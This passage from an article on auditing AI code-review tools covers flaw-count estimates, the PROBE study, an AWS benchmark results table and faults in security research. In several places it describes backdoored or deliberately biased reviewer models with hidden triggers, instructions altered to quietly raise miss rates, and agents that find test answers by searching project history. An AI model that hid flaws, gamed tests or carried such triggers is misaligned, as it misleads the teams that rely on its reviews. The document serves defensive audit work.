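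LAVA's larger test set, which contained a known total of 2,265 seeded flaws, shows how far off the estimate can be. The fuzzer found 16, and a second tool, which works out triggering inputs by solving equations, found 27. They had two in common, so the formula gives 216, less than a tenth of the true number. Nearly all the flaws were in one program, where the fuzzer found none of 2,136 and the other tool found 18. In another program, base64, the formula gives about 32 flaws, closer to the true total of 44 but still too low.

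AI reviewers probably have the same problem. Paina, Müller and colleagues (*PROBE*, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed over 18 months, and had ten models search the code as it was before the fixes. The highest recall was 20.8%. The models reported similar kinds of bug to one another. Compared with the maintainers' fixes, their reports included more local mistakes, such as wrong arithmetic, and fewer forgotten input types. Within a given kind of bug, the bugs reported in repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the maintainers' fixes.

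Two such reviewers could agree on many bugs, produce a low estimate of what remained, and still have missed most of what the maintainers later fixed. Most of these bugs weren't security flaws. Despite the models' low recall, many of their other findings may still have been valid, since a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the sampled findings that matched no maintainer fix. Using more models helps to a limited extent. In 40 runs with extra background on the code, the ten models in *HoF-Bench* all missed the same 11 flaws, nine of which were in C.

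The estimate can also be too high. Two tools rarely raise the same false alarm, so unconfirmed findings add to each tool's count without adding to the overlap. The estimate also rises when the tools search different parts of a program. An auditor should confirm the findings first, then treat the estimate as a likely minimum if both tools searched the same code.

Comparing two tools can help find a blind spot that only one of them has. Suppose tool A usually finds half of the flaws that tool B finds. If B finds ten real missing ownership checks, A would miss all ten by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The auditor doesn't need to suspect ownership checks beforehand, and A's supplier doesn't control which flaws B finds.

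### AWS's Deception Benchmark

The largest recent test of this kind is the Deception Benchmark, which AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, released in September 2026. It measures whether models can tell real flaws from code that only looks dangerous. It has 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, covering more than 70 categories of flaw. AWS's *The state of AI for security* explains that 9,695 of them count towards the score. The other 5,127 are mixed in to make it harder to tune a model to the test.

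In 6,988 of the scored samples, the flawed and safe versions differ by a subtle fix. The other 2,707 keep the code the same and change its surroundings, for example by adding a network rule that blocks the attack. AWS generated the samples, tested them on leading models and made them harder, discarding any that the models easily got right.

Several reviewers checked each label without seeing one another's answers, and AWS moved samples with unresolved disputes to the unscored group. People then checked 100 scored samples and found no errors, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. AWS publishes the samples but withholds the labels, so anyone who wants an official score has to submit answers for AWS to mark.

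AWS tested 12 models from five companies with two sets of instructions. In one, it asked directly whether the code was vulnerable, and in the other, it asked for proof that an attacker could exploit it.

| Model | Direct question: safe code flagged | Direct question: flaws missed | Proof required: safe code flagged | Proof required: flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
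| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 31.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.9% | 32.0% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 63.6% | 12.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89.2% | 1.2% | 45.2% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
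| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 32.5% | 16.4% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

AWS's minimum for production use is an error rate below 10% on both measures, and none of the 24 combinations met it. The highest accuracy was 79.3%, for Claude Opus 5 with proof required, compared with about 50% for guessing. AWS writes that with the direct question the models caught "up to 95 percent" of real flaws, but in its own table 95% is the lowest figure.

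Mistral Large shows why an auditor needs safe samples as well as flawed ones. When asked the direct question, it missed almost no flaws because it flagged nearly every sample, including safe ones. It would almost never report code as clean, although such a result would be very reassuring.

An instruction requiring proof raised GPT-5.4's miss rate from 1.5% to 33.6%. Anyone who controls a reviewer's instructions could therefore sharply raise its miss rate and truthfully describe the change as a way to reduce false alarms. An audit has to use the same instructions as the team's daily reviews.

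These rates don't predict how a commercial reviewer will perform on ordinary code. AWS chose samples that models find difficult, and about half of the samples are flawed, a much higher share than in most pull requests. The models also answered in a single pass without tools. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* cautions against treating the results as a direct measure of complete security products. AWS doubts that more passes would help a model that can't tell an effective protection from an ineffective one, but didn't test this.

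The benchmark is also poorly suited to finding deliberate bias. AWS's results table doesn't separate the kinds of flaw, so a model with a blind spot for one of the 70 categories could still score well. And because the samples are public, a supplier could train a model to recognise them and analyse them without the bias, even if the supplier didn't have the labels.

### Faults in the tests themselves

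Research on language models and security often has faults that would also undermine an audit. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, for the 2026 NDSS security conference) checked all 72 relevant papers from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine common faults. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults they contained. Papers on repairing and detecting vulnerabilities had the most faults on average, and those on fuzzing had the fewest.

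The most common fault, in 73.6% of the papers, was failing to identify the exact model. To show why this matters, Evertz and colleagues repeated an experiment in detecting hateful posts with three versions of GPT-4. Recall was 82% with one version, 41% with another and 62% with the third. An AI code reviewer's recall could also change after an update, so an audit report that names only "GPT-4" would be of little use.

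Test answers can also leak into training. In an experiment with a small model, adding 20% of the test examples to the training data raised its F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. But leakage isn't inevitable. The same researchers tested seven other models, four of them commercial, on 100 developers' notes from a well-known vulnerability collection. Given the first half of each note, none of the models could complete any of them.

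NIST warns that an AI agent may also find answers during the test, by looking up how developers solved a problem or by searching the project's history and leftover files. Paina and colleagues prevented this by cutting off network access and deleting the history. NIST also found that its system for reviewing records of agents' work became better at spotting such shortcuts when it had the intended solutions, and NIST suggests sharing solutions only on request. The auditor therefore needs a complete answer key that the tool must never be able to access.

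Wrong labels are another risk, particularly when a model supplies them. In *PROBE*, an AI agent and a person independently checked the same 100 reference bugs. The agent rejected 17 and the person 12, with only six in common. Running each flawed program takes more work than asking another model, but it is a better way to check whether a label is right.

### What an audit can establish about intent

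An audit can show what a tool misses and under what conditions, but not why. Suppose the photo site's reviewer finds 57 of 60 missing ownership checks in other projects, but only 6 when an auditor puts the same 60 into the site's own code. The gap is too large to be chance, and the difficulty of the flaws can't explain it because they are the same in both tests.

The gap could still have an innocent cause. The site's custom instructions might exempt a folder, or its files might be too long for the model to read in full. The auditor can test these explanations by removing the instructions and shortening the files. If the gap persists, deliberate bias becomes more plausible, and inspecting the model's internals might help narrow down the cause. Even then, training could have created the weakness by accident, as CrowdStrike suspects happened with DeepSeek-R1.

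Evidence of intent comes mainly from records of who changed what and when. Even complete records don't always establish intent, as with Jia Tan's public request to turn off ifunc.

Evertz and colleagues recommend recording the exact model and version, how and when the tester used it, the instructions, the settings and any processing of the output. To audit a tool in daily use, an investigator also needs the code and text given to the tool for each review, its full response, and every failed or repeated run. A log of changes to instructions, settings and suppression lists would show who could have caused a new blind spot.

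A customer can keep all of those records, but only the supplier has the training-data and fine-tuning history and the provenance records showing whether the release the auditor tested is the one customers ran. Without the supplier's cooperation, or a legal power to demand the records, an outside auditor may be able to prove that a bias exists but never learn where it came from.

Even before anyone establishes whether the misses were intentional, the team can stop relying on clean results for the affected kind of flaw and recheck the changes that passed since the misses began.

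### Who could run the audit

Suppliers are best placed to test their tools often, but someone inside the company may have introduced the bias. Security firms have the expertise, but many sell competing products. AWS has a similar conflict because it writes the test, keeps the labels and scores its own model alongside its rivals'.

*Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) describes a service, planned by LAVA's developers, that would deal with part of the problem. It would give toolmakers new programs on request, seeded with flaws unknown to them, and grade the results automatically. A public body could run something similar for buyers. NIST already maintains Juliet, a collection that had 86,864 small flawed programs when Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues described it, but the programs are public and too simple to stand in for real software.

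The auditor should use ordinary customer accounts, so that the supplier can't provide a specially prepared version of the tool. It would also need new samples regularly, because the supplier of a hosted reviewer receives every sample the reviewer checks and could add it to the next model's training data. Creating these samples is a lot of work but feasible, since two undergraduates with no background in software security added more than 60 flaws to Magma in one semester.

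Buyers would still have to do some testing themselves, because a public body can't include every company's code in its samples. A trigger aimed at the photo site might appear only in that site's code. The site's developers could test the reviewer on their own code by planting a few flaws in it, ideally ones written by someone who doesn't choose or configure the reviewer.
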